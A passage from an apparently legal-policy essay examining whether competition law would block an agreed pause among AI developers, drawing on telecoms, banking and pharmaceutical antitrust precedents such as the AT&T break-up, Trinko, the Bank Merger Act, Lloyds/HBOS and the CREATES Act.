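Judges rarely calculate this precisely. Under the rule of reason, they would also ask whether each developer could have fixed the flaw alone, which would probably remove the $25 million. The European results meet only one of the four conditions in Article 101(3), and the developers would still have to show that the agreement was indispensable and left enough competition. If they failed, European courts would award subscribers their actual loss, without tripling it, but the Commission could also fine the developers. In the UK, the CMA would have to extend its climate policy to AI safety before it counted benefits to people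 outside the market.

The European result is also sensitive to how much the delay reduces the chance of the attack. If the reduction were one in ten thousand instead of one in a thousand, the subscribers' share of that benefit would fall from $50 million to $5 million. Their total gain would then be $30 million, which is less than their $40 million loss, so the agreement would fail under the guidelines. It would still pass on the reasoning in CECED. The developers bear the burden of proof, and nobody has data that would let a court determine which probability is right.

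## What telecoms law shows: regulation rarely removes competition law

Even if US courts will not weigh safety against competition, developers could argue that an AI safety statute displaces competition law altogether. Lawyers use the term "implied immunity" for cases where a court finds that a regulatory statute exempts conduct from antitrust law without saying so. US telephone companies argued for this immunity many times and usually lost, even though a specialist regulator oversaw their prices.

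### The case that broke up AT&T

By the 1970s AT&T was the largest company in the world. Its local companies served most US telephones, and it owned the main long-distance network and Western Electric, which made its equipment. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulated its interstate business, and state commissions regulated its local service. In November 1974 the Justice Department sued AT&T for monopolisation, alleging among other things that it obstructed rivals that needed to connect to its network.

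AT&T claimed immunity, arguing that regulators already supervised it closely and that their public-interest standard was incompatible with antitrust law's preference for competition. The judge asked for the opinion of the FCC, which did not support blanket immunity. The FCC claimed exclusive power only over who could enter or leave the market, its own orders to connect networks, and tariffs (published prices and terms of service) that it had approved or prescribed after an investigation.

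In *United States v. American Tel. & Tel. Co.* (1976), Judge Joseph Waddy ruled that regulation did not give AT&T blanket immunity from antitrust law. The Communications Act of 1934 contained no general exemption, so AT&T had to show that the Act and antitrust law could not be reconciled. Judge Harold Greene, who took over the case in 1978, reconsidered the question and agreed. He noted that Congress had expressly exempted other industries, and even some activities of telephone companies, but not the conduct in this case (*United States v. American Telephone & Telegraph Co.*, U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 1978).

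The argument still delayed the case against AT&T considerably. The court halted the exchange of evidence for almost 22 months while it considered whether AT&T was immune, and AT&T's appeals halted it again for most of 1977. A developer that raised the same defence in a suit over a 75-day pause could complete the pause long before the court ruled, although it might owe damages afterwards.

AT&T also had allies in government. According to the Federal Judicial Center's *The Breakup of "Ma Bell"*, the Defense Department warned in 1981 that a break-up would endanger military communications, and a task force from several departments formally recommended that President Reagan drop the case. William Baxter, who ran the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, continued it anyway. AT&T settled in January 1982 and gave up its local companies on 1 January 1984. Customers then paid more for telephone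 service and were less satisfied with it, though the industry became far more competitive.

Thomas Kauper (2009), one of the officials who brought the case, admitted that they had no complete plan for telecommunications when they filed it. He did not think they needed one, because US antitrust laws "stand on their own" unless Congress clearly directs otherwise. Antitrust officials could therefore bring a case in the AI industry without a plan for it, even if a safety regulator already had a careful one.

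### Verizon v. Trinko

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 required the established local telephone companies to share their networks with new competitors. Its savings clause provides that nothing in the Act shall "modify, impair, or supersede" the antitrust laws.

In late 1999 several competitors complained that Verizon was not filling their orders for access to its network. Verizon agreed to pay the US Treasury $3 million in a settlement with the FCC, and New York's regulator made it pay its competitors $10 million. The day after the FCC settlement, the law firm of Curtis Trinko sued Verizon for damages. The firm bought its telephone service from AT&T, one of those competitors.

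In *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (2004), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the savings clause in the Telecommunications Act of 1996 ruled out implied immunity from antitrust law. The court said that without the clause, the Act would in some respects have been a good candidate for such immunity. The law firm still lost, because the clause preserved existing antitrust claims without creating new ones, and existing law seldom requires a company to help its rivals.

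The court then asked whether it should widen that duty, and the existing regulation weakened the law firm's case. An antitrust suit adds little if a regulator already deters and remedies harm to competition, and the FCC and New York's regulator had acted quickly on the complaints. A suit also has drawbacks, since judges would have to settle a stream of technical disputes about network access, and their mistakes could discourage legitimate competition.

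In *Trinko*, the court said that antitrust law is worth its disadvantages where nothing in a regulatory scheme "performs the antitrust function". An AI developer might cite the case and argue that a safety regulator already supervises it, but a safety law may not perform that function. California's SB 53, for instance, does not make anyone responsible for keeping the market open.

Developers would have a better argument that regulation displaces antitrust law if the safety regulator had a duty to protect competition. Congress might add that duty to stop large companies from using safety rules against newcomers, but courts might then become less willing to hear the newcomers' own antitrust claims.

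The American Antitrust Institute (2018), which favours strong enforcement, objects to a broader version of this deference, in which courts do not apply antitrust law while a regulator guides a market towards competition. It argues that some transitions never end, citing markets under the FCC and the federal energy regulator. The same could happen with AI if courts agreed not to apply antitrust law until the technology was safe, since nobody can say when that will be.

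### Price squeezes in California and Germany

A company can harm a rival through a price squeeze, which means charging the rival a high price for something it needs while charging the public a low price for the finished product. Suppose a telephone company charges a rival $25 a month for each broadband line and charges its own customers $28 a month for the finished service. If the rival spends another $5 a month on each customer and matches the $28 price, it loses $2 a month on every customer it wins.

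Internet providers in California that leased AT&T's lines to sell broadband accused it of doing this. According to Davis Polk (2009), a law firm, the FCC had approved a merger on condition that AT&T's wholesale price did not exceed its retail price. The telephone company in the example above would meet that condition and still drive its rival out.

The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the price-squeeze claim in *Pacific Bell Telephone v. linkLine* (2009). *Pacific Bell v. linkLine*, by the law firm WilmerHale, explains that a plaintiff must now prove a separate violation in one of the two markets. The plaintiff must show either that antitrust law required the company to supply its rival or that the company's retail price was predatory, which broadly means below cost. AT&T's duty to supply the providers came from the FCC's condition rather than antitrust law, so they could not make the first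 argument.

Deutsche Telekom lost on similar facts. From 1998 it charged competitors more for access to its telephone lines than it charged its own customers. German regulators had set the wholesale prices and had some control over the retail prices too. In May 2003 the European Commission fined the company €12.6 million for abusing its dominant position. The Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the fine in *Deutsche Telekom AG v Commission* (2010).

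Deutsche Telekom argued that its regulator was responsible for the margin squeeze. The court held that the squeeze was the company's own conduct because it still had enough scope to adjust its retail prices.

The court approved the Commission's use of the "as-efficient-competitor" test to decide whether the squeeze was abusive. The test is whether Deutsche Telekom could have sold retail access without a loss if it had paid its own wholesale prices. With a wholesale price of €12 a line and a retail price of €11, for example, it would have lost €1 on each line before any other costs. The Commission also had to show that the squeeze made it harder for competitors to enter the market, and the court found that it had done so.

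The court accepted that the German regulators might themselves have broken EU law, and that the Commission could have sued Germany. Robert O'Donoghue, writing in Competition Policy International (2008) after an earlier ruling in the case, complained that the company had borne most of the consequences of the Commission's failure to sue. He has a point, since a regulated company has to work with prices that it cannot fully control. But the European Commission (2010) drew the broad lesson from its victory that national regulators' decisions do not shield dominant companies from competition law.

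### Why the results differed

The US and European courts reached different results, but neither treated regulation as immunity from competition law. They disagreed about what competition law requires of a dominant company. Under US law, a company that may refuse to supply a rival may generally also charge it a high price. In the EU, a margin squeeze is an abuse in itself, even if neither the wholesale price nor the retail price would be unlawful alone.

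Competition law also ranks differently in the US and the EU. In the US, Congress passed both the Sherman Act and the telecommunications statutes, so judges must reconcile two laws of equal rank. EU competition law is in a treaty that overrides national regulators' decisions. If the Court of Justice had deferred to the German regulator, any member state could have protected its own telephone company by approving the company's prices. The AI Act also ranks below the treaty, so the AI Office could not displace Article 101 by approving a pause.

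The US Supreme Court also had a practical reason for caution in *Trinko*. Private plaintiffs can sue for triple damages, and the Court warned of "interminable litigation" on top of the remedies that the regulators already offered. In *Deutsche Telekom*, by contrast, a public authority had chosen and investigated the case.

### When conduct falls between two agencies

A statute can also remove one agency's power without giving it to another. The FTC Act exempts common carriers, such as telephone companies, which must serve everyone on fair terms, from the FTC's authority. In 2014 the FTC sued AT&T's mobile business for slowing the internet connections of customers who had paid for unlimited data. AT&T was a common carrier for voice calls, but mobile data was not then a common-carrier service.

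AT&T argued that its status as a common carrier exempted the whole company from the FTC's authority. Three appeal judges agreed in 2016. This left a gap, because the FTC could not sue the company and the FCC's common-carrier rules did not cover the service. In *FTC v. AT&T Mobility* (2018), a larger panel of the same court reversed the decision, holding that the exemption depends on the company's activity, so the FTC could sue over mobile data. The FCC had supported the FTC. AT&T settled in 2019 for $60 million.

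The case concerned consumer protection, but the same exemption limits the FTC's power over competition. It does not limit the Justice Department's power under the Sherman Act.

Suppose Congress created an AI licensing agency and barred the FTC from acting against "licensed frontier developers". Google would need a licence for its Gemini models. If the exemption covered everything a licensed company did, the FTC would also lose its power over Google's advertising business, which an AI safety agency would have no reason to supervise. Other technology companies could try to escape the FTC by getting a licence for one small model. Congress could prevent both problems by exempting only specified activities, such as taking part in a test the agency had ordered.

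The scope of an exemption based on activity can still change. In 2015 the FCC reclassified mobile data as a common-carrier service, which removed it from the FTC's jurisdiction until the FCC reversed the decision. If an AI statute exempted "frontier" models and let the safety regulator decide which models counted, the regulator could change the limits of the FTC's power in the same way.

### What an AI statute should say

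If an AI safety statute had a savings clause like the one in the 1996 Act, developers could not claim implied immunity from antitrust law. The clause would cause little trouble if the regulator ordered each developer separately to stop, because developers that obey such orders have not agreed to anything. But if the regulator could make rivals negotiate a common pause, Congress would have to exempt those negotiations expressly, or developers might violate antitrust law by obeying the regulator.

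If a statute doesn't address competition law, the courts have to decide whether competition law still applies. In *Essential Communications Systems Inc. v. American Telephone & Telegraph Company*, John Gibbons (1979) wrote that judges should assume it does "unless clearly displaced". Competition law would therefore almost certainly still apply under a statute that only required incident reports. Companies would have a stronger case for immunity under a statute with licences, resident evaluators and limits on the pace of development, as *Trinko* suggests, and securities firms have won immunity under a four-factor test. If such a statute didn't address competition law, it could lead to years of litigation like AT&T's.

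Gibbons' case also shows that a company gets little protection from antitrust suits when a regulator merely lets its plan go ahead. After the FCC struck down AT&T's ban on other companies' equipment in 1968, AT&T required customers to attach such equipment through a device leased from AT&T. It said the device protected the network. Essential Communications sold an answering machine and alleged that AT&T's New Jersey subsidiary supplied identical machines without the device. The FCC was unsure whether the device was necessary, but let the requirement take effect while it studied the question. The appeal court held that the FCC had neither compelled nor approved the requirement, so the antitrust suit could continue.

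Even a regulator's explicit approval may not shield conduct from competition law. In 1978 the FCC brought AT&T and its long-distance rivals together to negotiate what the rivals would pay to connect to local networks, and it approved their interim agreement as being in the public interest. One rival, whose corporate predecessor had signed the agreement, later sued AT&T over the charges. In *US Transmission Systems v. American Tel. & Tel. Co.* (1983), Judge Robert Sweet refused to dismiss the case because the companies had negotiated the terms themselves and the FCC had approved them largely to avoid long litigation, without finding the rates just and reasonable. AT&T could still claim immunity later on the basis of other regulatory action.

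Amodei's request that the government mediate safety talks could lead to a similar case. Suppose CAISI hosts four developers, they agree to wait 60 days before using a new model to build the next one, and CAISI declares the agreement to be in the public interest. A subscriber could sue and cite Sweet's ruling. The developers would have a better defence if a statute empowered CAISI to approve such agreements, and if CAISI had examined the evidence for a 60-day wait and could have chosen a different period.

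In other industries, a regulator's approval has protected companies from competition law. When buyers of rail transport accused railroads of conspiring to fix freight rates for wheat, *Wheat Rail Freight Rate Antitrust Litigation* (William Bauer, 1985) upheld the railroads' immunity because the Interstate Commerce Commission had approved the rates. Congress had regulated railroads much more closely than telephone companies since 1920, and had expressly let the commission authorise some anticompetitive arrangements.

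Legal compulsion gives a company stronger protection because the company has no choice. The Italian match manufacturers therefore escaped a fine for conduct the law required. Congedo notes that authorities could have fined them if the law had only suggested or facilitated that conduct.

### One dominant company and several rivals

Most of these cases concern one powerful company that treated its competitors badly, whereas a pause is an agreement among competitors. *Trinko* is therefore a weak precedent for developers that want to pause together. The court was reluctant to make Verizon deal with its rivals partly because forced negotiation might lead to collusion, which the court called "the supreme evil of antitrust". A cartel is also easier for judges to deal with, because a court can tell four developers to end their agreement, whereas it would have had to supervise prices and orders for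 years to make Verizon share its network.

Telephone customers faced another obstacle. Under a 1922 Supreme Court decision, customers generally cannot recover antitrust damages for a rate that a carrier has filed with its regulator, even if the carriers conspired to set it. AI subscribers do not face this obstacle because AI developers file no such rates. The same decision still allowed the government to sue carriers that fixed rates together, even if the regulator had approved them.

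In one respect, though, AI developers might have a stronger claim to immunity than AT&T had. By the 1970s the FCC was opening telephone markets to competition, so an antitrust case often served the same purpose as its regulation. But if a safety regulator approved a temporary pause in competition between developers, an antitrust plaintiff would be asking the court to end it. If Congress had clearly empowered the regulator to approve pauses, a court might find the two laws impossible to reconcile, which AT&T never showed.

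## What banking and securities law shows: stability can be put first, by rule

Securities firms persuaded the Supreme Court that antitrust law could not apply alongside their regulation, an argument that had failed for AT&T. Banks lost a similar argument in 1963, but Congress then gave them a procedure under which judges may weigh a community's needs against lost competition. In two later crises, the British and Swiss authorities put financial stability ahead of competition.

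### A merger that the regulator approved and the Court blocked

In November 1960 the boards of Philadelphia National Bank and Girard Trust Corn Exchange Bank approved a merger. The banks were the second and third largest of 42 commercial banks in the Philadelphia area, and together they would have held about 36% of its deposits. The Bank Merger Act of 1960 left the decision to the Comptroller of the Currency, the official who supervises national banks. Two other banking agencies and the Attorney General advised that the merger would harm competition. The Comptroller approved it anyway in February 1961, and the Justice Department sued the next day.

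In *United States v. Philadelphia National Bank* (1963), the Supreme Court blocked a merger that the Comptroller of the Currency had approved. The Bank Merger Act of 1960 required the Comptroller to consider competition but did not expressly exempt approved mergers from antitrust law. The Court would imply an exemption only if the two laws plainly contradicted each other, and it found that they did not. The Court also noted that the Comptroller did not have to hold a hearing or give competition any particular weight, and that the Act did not specifically provide for judicial review.

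The banks also argued that Philadelphia needed a bigger bank to attract business. The Court replied that a merger that harms competition is unlawful even if it may be beneficial "on some ultimate reckoning of social or economic debits and credits". The Court said that judges were not equipped to weigh such benefits against the harm to competition, and that Congress had already decided in favour of competition. It rejected the engineers' safety argument on similar grounds 15 years later.

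Another part of the opinion would trouble developers that want both strict safety rules and permission to slow down together. The banks cited the heavy regulation they were under, but the Court thought this weakened their case, because banks have less need to restrain one another if public rules already control dangerous competition. The Court left open the possibility of allowing a merger that was necessary to avert a threat to a bank's solvency.

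### The procedure that Congress wrote in 1966

Congress responded with the Bank Merger Act of 1966. With later amendments, the procedure works like this:

1. The banks apply to their federal regulator, which normally asks the Attorney General for a report on competition.
2. The regulator must reject a merger that would create a monopoly. It must also reject one that may substantially lessen competition, unless the benefits to the "convenience and needs" of the community clearly outweigh the harm.
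3. If the regulator approves the merger, the banks normally wait 30 days. The regulator and the Attorney General can agree to shorten this to 15. A merger that rescues a failing bank can go ahead at once.
4. Anyone who wants to challenge the merger under federal antitrust law must sue during the wait. The suit automatically suspends the approval unless the court orders otherwise.
5. The court considers the merger afresh, using the same test as the regulator, which may appear in court to defend its decision.
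6. If nobody sues in time, nobody can later attack the merger itself under federal antitrust law, except as monopolisation.

Congress told judges to weigh such benefits three years after the Court said they could not. Congress also copied the procedure into the law on companies that buy banks, and the version in *2020 US Code* (2020) has the same 30-day wait and 15-day minimum.

The bank regulator rules on a merger first, but a court can still block it. In *United States v. First City National Bank of Houston* (1967), the Comptroller had approved mergers in Houston and Philadelphia after finding that the benefits to the community clearly outweighed the harm to competition. The Supreme Court held that the banks had to prove this in court and that judges should reach their own view. A year later, in a case from Nashville, the Court added that banks must show they could not reasonably have obtained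 the same benefits without merging.

Judges can lift the automatic suspension, but the Supreme Court wanted them to keep it until the case ended unless the government's complaint was frivolous. In *First Midland Bank & Trust Co. v. Chem. Finan. Corp* (1977), a federal judge in Michigan thought there could be other grounds for lifting it.

In 2010 Congress made risk to the stability of the financial system another factor for the regulator to consider, according to the amendment notes on CustomsMobile, a website that reprints federal statutes. This can count against a merger, because a very large bank does more damage if it fails. Safety could also count against some cooperation between AI developers. If four companies adopted the same safeguard, one flaw in it would expose all their customers.

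### Adapting the procedure to a pause

Unlike present law, the 1966 procedure would let a court weigh a benefit other than competition and let AI developers know within weeks whether anyone was going to sue under federal antitrust law. But Congress designed the procedure for mergers, and its automatic suspension would work badly for a pause.

Suppose that on 5 March a safety regulator approves a 75-day pause requested by four developers. Under the bank timetable, they could not stop training until 4 April. If a subscriber sued on 3 April, the approval would be suspended, and the developers would have to keep competing until the trial ended or the judge lifted the suspension. This precaution is reasonable for banks, because courts find it hard to separate two companies once they have merged, but applied to a pause it would keep developers training models they believed to be dangerous.

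| Rule for bank mergers | Problem for a pause | Possible change |
|---|---|---|
| The parties wait up to 30 days after approval | Dangerous training may continue in the meantime | Let an urgent pause start at once, like the rescue of a failing bank |
| A suit suspends the approval | One subscriber could stop the pause | Let the pause continue unless a judge orders otherwise |
| Suits must begin during the wait | An urgent pause would have no wait | Allow 30 days for suits from the start of the pause and of each extension |
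| The time limit covers federal antitrust law | States could still sue under their own laws | Include state antitrust law expressly |
| The court weighs the community's convenience and needs | The phrase was not written for catastrophic risks | Name the risks that a court may weigh |

The first two changes would shift a lot of power to the regulator. A 75-day pause would usually end before a trial did, so the court could do little except award damages. Congress could reduce this problem by requiring a hearing within two weeks, where a judge could end a pause supported by little evidence.

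### How securities firms won implied immunity

Congress never wrote a comparable procedure for most cooperation between securities firms, so the courts had to decide how far antitrust law applied to it. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had cut off a securities dealer without giving him a fair hearing. The Supreme Court let his antitrust claim proceed. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the market regulator, had no power to review how the exchange enforced its rules in a particular case. The Court said it would imply antitrust immunity only where the securities law could not work without it, and only to the minimum extent necessary.

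The exchange won the next case, *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), although its members had fixed their commissions. The SEC had direct power over commission rates and had actively reviewed them for 15 years, so antitrust law would have penalised brokers for charging rates that the SEC allowed. By the time of the ruling, Congress and the SEC opposed fixed commissions, but the Court held that the immunity would continue because the SEC still had the power to reintroduce them.

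In *Credit Suisse Securities (USA) LLC v. Billing* (2007), the Court extended immunity to conduct that the SEC had already disapproved. When a company first sells shares to the public, investment banks usually form a group to market them. Sixty investors sued ten banks over the share sales of several hundred technology companies between 1997 and 2000. They alleged that the banks had agreed to sell popular new shares only to customers who accepted conditions such as buying more shares later at rising prices or paying unusually high commissions on other trades.

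In the lower court, the SEC wanted complete immunity for the banks, while the Justice Department's Antitrust Division wanted none. The investors argued that securities and antitrust law did not conflict, since both prohibited what the banks had allegedly done.

The Supreme Court disagreed because the line between legal and illegal conduct was fine. A bank may ask how many shares a customer hopes to hold in six months, but may not solicit orders for the days just after the sale. The same conversation might be evidence of either, so juries in different courts could reach different conclusions, and banks that feared triple damages would avoid even lawful cooperation. The Court also saw little need for antitrust suits, because the SEC enforced its own rules and had to consider competition when it made them, and investors could claim damages under securities law.

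Justice Clarence Thomas dissented because both of the main securities statutes preserve "any and all" other rights and remedies, which he thought included antitrust claims. The majority refused to read those general words so broadly. A savings clause in an AI statute would therefore be safer if it mentioned antitrust law by name, as the telecoms clause in *Trinko* did.

### The four factors applied to a pause

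The U.S. Supreme Court drew four factors from *Gordon* and a companion case about mutual funds. The table applies them to an agreement among developers to pause. The last column covers a hypothetical federal AI safety agency that can approve, change or forbid such agreements, under a statute that does not mention antitrust law.

| Factor | Present US law | With the imagined agency |
|---|---|---|
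| A regulator has legal authority to supervise the conduct | No federal body has it | Yes |
| The regulator uses that authority | No | Not at first |
| Applying both laws risks conflicting guidance or duties | Little risk, since no federal statute authorises a private pause | Yes, if the agency permits pauses that antitrust law would punish |
| The conduct lies at the centre of what the regulatory law covers | There is no federal AI safety statute for it to fall under | Yes, if slowing dangerous development is a main purpose |

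Under present law, developers would probably lose on all four. CAISI only tests models, and the export controls that the Commerce Department used in June govern who may receive a technology, not agreements between rivals. A state statute cannot impliedly repeal a federal one, so a state programme would still have to meet the conditions in *Parker* and *Midcal*.

The imagined agency would give developers a strong case, but it would have no regulatory record when it approved its first pause. In *Gordon*, the Court relied on 15 years of active review. In the mutual fund case, it accepted a record of more than three decades in which the SEC had knowingly left certain restrictions in place. The AI agency could build a record by reviewing joint tests and publishing rules, but a dangerous capability might appear first.

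The reasoning about evidence in *Billing* applies well to AI. Suppose the agency lets developers discuss when outside evaluators will need access to their models but forbids them to discuss launch dates. An engineer at developer A asks a counterpart at B, "Will your model be ready by May?" The answer might help schedule the evaluators, or it might help A decide how long it can safely delay its own launch. A specialist agency would probably judge the purpose of the question better than a jury.

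Implied immunity might also protect conduct the agency never approved. If the agency approved a 60-day pause and the developers secretly agreed to wait 90 days, they could cite *Billing* and argue that only the agency may punish the extra 30. The Court expressed no view on whether banks that divided up markets would be immune, so a secret extension motivated by profit might fall outside the immunity, but developers and their customers could spend years arguing about it.

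In *Billing*, investors who lost the antitrust claim could still sue under securities law, but an AI safety statute might give subscribers no claim. To avoid this, Congress could grant immunity expressly, limit it to the terms the agency had approved, and let customers sue over anything beyond those terms.

### Lloyds and HBOS

On 18 September 2008, three days after the American bank Lehman Brothers failed, Lloyds TSB agreed to buy HBOS, a large British bank whose share price and funding had become increasingly vulnerable. Seven years earlier, the government had blocked Lloyds TSB's purchase of a smaller bank, Abbey National, because it would have reduced competition, as Finextra's *Hewitt vetoes Lloyds/TSB Abbey merger* reported.

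British ministers could override a competition finding only on grounds listed in the Enterprise Act 2002, and financial stability was not among them. The Act did let a minister rely on a new ground while Parliament considered whether to add it. The Competition Appeal Tribunal's *Merger Action Group v Secretary of State* (2008) sets out what happened next:

- On 18 September the business secretary told the Office of Fair Trading (OFT), then the competition authority that examined mergers first, to report on the deal by 24 October.
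- On 7 October the government asked Parliament to add the stability of the UK financial system to the list. Both houses agreed, and the change took effect on 24 October.
- The OFT reported the same day that the merger might substantially lessen competition. This finding bound the minister, who could decide only whether stability justified the harm.
- On 31 October a new business secretary, Peter Mandelson, decided that it did. He relied particularly on submissions from the Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Services Authority, and spared the banks a full competition inquiry.

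The finding he overrode was cautious. The OFT's *Anticipated acquisition by Lloyds TSB plc of HBOS plc* (2008) found a "realistic prospect" of harm in personal current accounts, small-business banking and mortgages. A full inquiry would have taken 24 weeks and might have cleared the deal. But the OFT also expected HBOS to stay in the market with government support if the merger did not happen. Critics could therefore argue that the state could have saved the bank without losing a competitor.

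A group of Scottish bank customers took that argument to the tribunal on 28 November, and the tribunal rejected it 12 days later, after a two-day hearing. It reviewed whether the decision was lawful, not whether Mandelson had struck the right balance. If Parliament gave a minister the same kind of power, developers who challenged a pause could expect a similarly quick ruling, but only on whether the pause was lawful.

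### What later reviews said about the cost

The Independent Commission on Banking, which the government set up after the financial crisis, found in its *Final Report* (2011) that British retail banking was considerably more concentrated than ten years earlier. Challengers to the four biggest banks, most notably HBOS, had left the market, often because another bank absorbed them. The commission saw "no good reason" to deny customers the benefits of competition for the sake of stability. It reasoned that where competition had arguably made banks less stable, lax regulation had let them take excessive risks, so the remedy was better regulation.

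Few people wanted to undo the merger by then. The commission said in its interim report that a full reversal would waste the vast investment in combining the two businesses, according to Lock in *At a glance*. A parliamentary committee feared that competition policy would become politicised if one government reversed a merger that another had approved (UK Parliament, *Committee publishes findings on competition and choice in banking sector*).

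Lloyds had offered the OFT no remedies, and Mandelson cleared the deal without any. The European Commission later required Lloyds to sell part of its business as a condition of state aid. The banking commission wanted Lloyds to sell more, so that the sale would create a strong challenger. Lloyds separated TSB and listed it on the stock market in 2014, almost six years after the merger decision.

The structural damage is clear, but nobody has a good estimate of what all this cost customers. The CMA's *Retail banking final report appendices 7.1 to 10.2* describes a study of British banks from 1993 to 2004, which found that larger banks offered worse interest rates, or higher concentration led to worse rates, in 79% of the cases examined. But the period studied ended four years before the merger. The CMA also describes research on 50 countries that found more concentrated banking systems were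 more competitive.

Unlike this merger, a pause would leave the developers as separate companies that could resume competing when it ended. But its effects on competition could last longer if a newcomer ran out of money while waiting. Mandelson's successors had to repair the market years later, when doing so was much harder, so a minister who approved a pause in a hurry could ask for remedies at the same time, such as access to safety tests for small developers.

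### UBS and Credit Suisse

Switzerland had decided in advance who would act in a banking emergency. Under its Cartel Act, if the financial regulator, FINMA, considers a bank merger necessary to protect creditors, it may put creditors' interests first. FINMA then takes the place of the competition authority, but must ask it for an opinion.

The rule mattered in March 2023, when customers were withdrawing large sums from Credit Suisse. On 19 March the government announced that UBS, the country's biggest bank, would buy it, and FINMA allowed the merger to proceed without waiting for a competition review. The banks completed it on 12 June. The competition authority gave its opinion in September and recommended examining some markets more closely. FINMA closed the case in June 2024 without imposing conditions. It accepted that UBS had become stronger in some areas but did not think the merger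 would eliminate effective competition in any of them.

This was the quickest of the arrangements in finance, and it did not require Parliament to change the law halfway through, as Britain's had. But FINMA judged the competitive effects of a merger it had helped to bring about, and it would have been awkward for it to conclude 15 months later that the merger had harmed the market. The competition authority's opinion put a different view on record but could not change the result.

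FINMA's approval also applied only under Swiss law, so UBS needed clearance from competition authorities abroad, including the European Commission, which approved the deal in May 2023.

### From bank mergers to agreements between AI developers

A regulator can approve or reject a merger once, but an agreement to pause needs supervision throughout, because the companies stay independent and keep in touch about when to resume. In Britain, the Competition Act 1998 lets the government exclude an agreement from the ban on anticompetitive agreements if there are exceptional and compelling reasons of public policy. It used this power in March 2020 to let supermarkets coordinate supplies during the pandemic. A minister could use it for a pause without new legislation, though there would be no AI safety regulator to check what the developers did.

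Bank regulators have had decades to learn this kind of supervision. By 1963, federal examiners could inspect all of a bank's affairs whenever they thought it necessary, and banks tended to follow their recommendations without a formal order. Amodei's proposed evaluators would need years to build the same experience.

AI regulators would also have much less to measure. When two banks propose to merge, officials can count their deposits in each city and estimate how many customers would lose a choice. They can inspect a failing bank's accounts to see how soon it will run out of money. An AI agency would have no comparable figures for the danger a pause was meant to reduce.

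## What pharmaceutical law shows: safety rules can be used against rivals

Medicines regulators can require trials, count side effects and compare one drug with another, which gives them data that an AI agency would lack. Even so, drug companies have used safety concerns to hold back competitors, and competition authorities have had to decide when they could intervene without doing the medicines regulator's job.

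### Samples of dangerous drugs

Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children around 1960. Celgene later sold it in the US as a cancer treatment called Thalomid. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medicines regulator, can require a safety programme, called a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy (REMS), for drugs with serious risks. The strictest programmes limit who can prescribe, dispense and receive the drug.

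A company that wants to sell a cheap generic copy of a drug must show the FDA that the copy acts in the body like the original. It needs samples of the original for that test, and would normally buy them from a wholesaler. But if the original's maker controls every sale, it can refuse to sell the generic company the samples, and the company can't run the test.

Several makers refused to supply samples, citing their safety programmes. The worry had some basis, since thalidomide is just as dangerous to a volunteer in a generic company's trial as to a patient. But a maker that supplied samples could expect to lose much of its income from the drug once the generic went on sale.

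Two of the main disputes went to a federal court in New Jersey. Actelion sued first, in September 2012. It wanted the court to declare that it had no duty to supply generic companies with samples of its drugs Tracleer and Zavesca, according to *FTC Chimes In On Restricted Distribution and Generic Competition* (Karst, 2013). In 2014 Mylan sued Celgene over the cancer drugs Thalomid and Revlimid. The makers could cite *Trinko*, because US antitrust law seldom requires a company to help its rivals. The FTC filed a brief in each case. In Actelion's, it argued that makers may improperly use restricted distribution to impede generics, and in Mylan's it added that this could violate antitrust law (FTC, 2014). Both cases settled, Mylan's in 2019, so no appeal court ruled on the argument.

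The FDA did not think safety required makers to refuse to share samples with generic companies, but it could do little to stop them. The 2007 statute behind these programmes already barred makers from using them to block generics, yet gave generic companies no right to sue. The FDA could write to a maker to say that a generic company's precautions were adequate. When the GAO, Congress's audit office, interviewed companies about these letters, three of five makers said the letters addressed their safety concerns, but three of four generic companies found them useless because they did not oblige anyone to share samples.

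In 2018 the FDA also began to publish the complaints it had received from generic companies. Citeline's *REMS Abuse Website* counted 164 inquiries about 52 drugs. According to RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists, 31 of them concerned Celgene's drugs and 26 concerned Actelion's. HealthLeaders noted that the FDA had not investigated the allegations. Just under half of the drugs had a REMS that restricted distribution, so if the complaints were accurate, makers were also withholding drugs that had no such restriction.

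### How the CREATES Act divided the question

Congress dealt with the problem in December 2019 by passing the CREATES Act. The text in the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs* gives a generic company this route when a REMS restricts distribution:

1. The company asks the FDA to authorise it to obtain samples. If it plans to test on people, it normally has to show that its precautions are comparable to those in the maker's programme.
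2. The FDA must grant the authorisation within 120 days if the company meets the conditions. The authorisation states that supplying the samples will not violate the REMS.
3. The company sends the maker the authorisation and a written request.
4. The maker has 31 days to deliver enough samples, at no more than the latest wholesale price and without further conditions.
5. If the maker fails to deliver, the company can sue. A court that finds in its favour orders the sale and awards legal costs. If the maker had no legitimate business reason for the delay, the court also awards a sum large enough to deter such delays, up to the maker's whole revenue from the drug while it delayed.

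If a drug earns $2 million a day and its maker delivers the samples 100 days late, the award could reach $200 million. The Act also says the maker is not liable if the generic company handles the samples carelessly, which removes a legitimate reason for refusing to supply them.

The FDA decides whether the generic company can use the drug safely, and a court decides whether the maker supplied it on fair terms. For drugs without such safety restrictions, the FDA explains, the company can ask the maker for the drug without FDA authorisation. The company does not have to prove that antitrust law required the maker to help, which was the hard part after *Trinko*, but a savings clause leaves antitrust law in force.

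The FDA had issued 60 authorisations and refused only two when Citeline's *Generic Sample Access Process For REMS-Protected Brands Now Includes Agency Timeline* reported on the scheme. These figures suggest that ordinary precautions can usually answer the safety objection, although generic companies probably apply only when they expect to succeed.

Drug makers can also use patents on safety programmes to delay rivals. Jazz Pharmaceuticals patented the distribution system for its narcolepsy drug and listed the patent in the FDA's Orange Book. If the owner of a listed patent sues a competitor for infringement, the FDA may have to wait up to 30 months before it approves the competing drug. In 2022 the FTC told a court that patents on distribution systems do not belong on the list (Schneider, 2022, *FTC files amicus brief challenging REMS patent listings in FDA's Orange Book*). In 2023 an appeal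 court upheld an order to remove the patent. An AI developer could try something similar by patenting a safeguard and then lobbying a regulator to require it.

### Avastin and Lucentis

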